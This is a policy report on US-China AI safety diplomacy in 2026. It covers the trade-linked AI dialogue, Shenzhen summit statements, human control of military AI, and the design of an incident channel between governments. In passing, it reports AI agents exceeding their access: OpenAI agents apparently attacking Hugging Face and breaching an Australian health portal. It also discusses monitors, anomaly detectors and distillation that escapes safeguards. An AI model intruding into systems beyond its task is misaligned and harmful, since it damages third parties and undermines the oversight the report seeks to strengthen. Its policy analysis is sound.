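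By Bessent's reasoning, talks depend on an American lead, which supporters of withholding think talking might endanger. His reasoning also implies that talks would become harder if China caught up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries allow, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster.

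The September agreement came out of trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* gives the Chinese commerce ministry's account. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade talks, set up the AI dialogue under the same arrangement. They held its first session during the 20–23 September consultations and exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI.

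Placing the dialogue there helps because both men have access to their presidents and already meet regularly. But the same officials also negotiate tariffs and chip controls, which makes it harder to follow Sheehan's warning against trading chip controls for safety work.

The U.S. and Chinese governments published nearly identical terms after their presidents met in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese text uses "AI" instead. Both texts include a bilateral channel for incidents. The next exchange is set for "by November 2026" in the White House text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

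Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested future sessions could cover how to respond to uncontrollable agents and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state actors. It also reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the dialogue but said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. The Trump administration opposes that kind of global regulation, so the two sides agree more on holding talks than on what the talks should achieve.

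In the same month, the United States accused Chinese companies of copying American models. If the accusation is right, it supports part of the case for withholding safety mechanisms, because a company that copies a model may also misuse whatever access comes with a safety exchange. But a company that copies a model by distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers, could obtain much of the original's capability without the monitors and other external safeguards around it. An American official might then have more reason to want Chinese developers to have a good monitor, provided that they could receive it without access to another company's model.

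### From best practices to Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two sides expected to use their next talks to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology. He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks.

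"Best practices" could refer to several levels of detail. The two sides might compare when developers test their models, who can delay a release and how an outside tester gets access. Sharing these rules would reveal little. They might instead compare elicitation methods, which would do more for safety but could also strengthen a rival's models. It's unclear from Bessent's remarks which he meant, and he said only that he expected an exchange, not that one had taken place.

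Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for better communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The account doesn't mention the incident channel or the dialogue that Bessent had described nine days earlier. The presidents promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China was threatening countermeasures against the latest American chip restrictions.

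Trump told reporters that he and Xi both saw some minimal safeguards as a good thing. When they asked what these would involve, he said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

Bessent announced a more specific result the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This would extend the Lima agreement from nuclear weapons to major operations of any kind, but VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it.

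The missing text matters because "involved" is vague. It could describe a commander who studies a proposed attack for an hour or one who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. Developing some together would be a technical task that wouldn't require either side to reveal a weapon's design.

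UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, says the two sides later confirmed 27 November as the date of the next session, after several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. On 24 November, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. Both articles are evidence that a meeting was planned, but they don't establish that it took place or that the two sides exchanged any testing practices there.

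Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from warnings after an accident to rules that might prevent one. The Trump administration has resisted binding rules at home, so it is unclear whether it could promise anything on behalf of American developers.

### What an incident channel needs

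Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that before the two countries could warn each other about serious AI incidents, both would need to make major AI companies report them at home. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff dedicated to the work.

Governments set very different deadlines for reporting incidents. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Chinese cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident and most other operators four hours. The Chinese rules cover network security in general, so they may not apply to AI failures that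 don't affect a network.

Reports in California also go to a state office, while the federal government would operate the channel. The state's definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it might not cover an agent that breaks into a foreign website and only reads some files.

OpenAI took about a week to establish that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If a developer takes seven days to identify its agents and another 15 to report them, a foreign government could wait 22 days for an explanation. By then, the government may have concluded that the attack was deliberate.

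Preventing that mistake is one of the main purposes of a channel. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who asked how either government could assure the other that an AI agent's intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not an attack. A phone call helps only if the caller has evidence, so the caller's staff would need logs that show what task the agent had, when it left that task and whether anyone told it to. A good monitor would record most of this, so the channel depends partly on each country's own monitoring.

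The threshold for a call is still open. Berkowitz noted in September that neither the kind of incident nor the form of notification was clear. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to a website or another internet resource in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The two proposals would treat some cases differently:

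| Incident | Unauthorised access as the trigger | Serious harm as the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a foreign health portal and changes nothing | Call | No call |
| An agent's accidental cyberattack closes a foreign hospital | Call | Call |
| Trading agents with valid accounts cause a market crash | No call | Call |
| A developer finds that its agents tried to enter a foreign network and failed | No call | No call |

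The first row resembles a real case. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The last row is a near miss. Neither trigger covers it, although reporting it could give the other country time to protect itself.

As with an anomaly detector, a lower threshold catches more incidents but interrupts more people. Suppose companies in one country report 1,000 incidents a year, of which 50 involve unauthorised access to the other country's systems and two cause serious harm. Calling about every case of unauthorised access would mean about one call a week, while calling only about serious harm would mean about two a year. Weekly calls would keep the staff in practice and teach each side what is normal for the other. They would also regularly inform each side of the other's failures, which it could use for propaganda or to plan an attack.

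Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Engineers on both sides may be able to agree quickly on what happened in an accident, but after an attack, the government receiving the call will suspect the caller of lying. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly, so the staff would need the authority to wake them.

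A communication channel also helps in a crisis only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff who exchange routine reports every week may be easier to reach in a crisis than a minister, though a government that wants to show anger can stop them from answering too. Triolo thinks the AI channel could stay useful in tense periods if both sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

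### What has not been shared

None of these exchanges gave a direct competitor an anomaly detector fitted to a frontier developer's own agents. Nvidia adopted a text classifier, and Facebook adopted a tool for detecting known images. Both detect harms defined in advance, and neither needs a record of what the recipient's systems normally do.

Developers have also not shared the logs they use to build their baselines. The shared indicators of distillation describe suspicious customers, which reveals much less than logs of weeks of ordinary work by a company's agents would. OpenAI and Anthropic let each other question their models, but not read the models' activations or see their monitors' alerts.

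Governments have shared still less across the rivalry between the United States and China. Allied institutes have tested private models together, but in their September texts the Chinese and American governments promised only talks and a channel for incidents. Running an American monitor on a Chinese developer's agents, or the reverse, would show whether the monitor caught anything. Neither government's published plans include such a test, which would need export lawyers, access to working agents, and staff from both sides in the same place.
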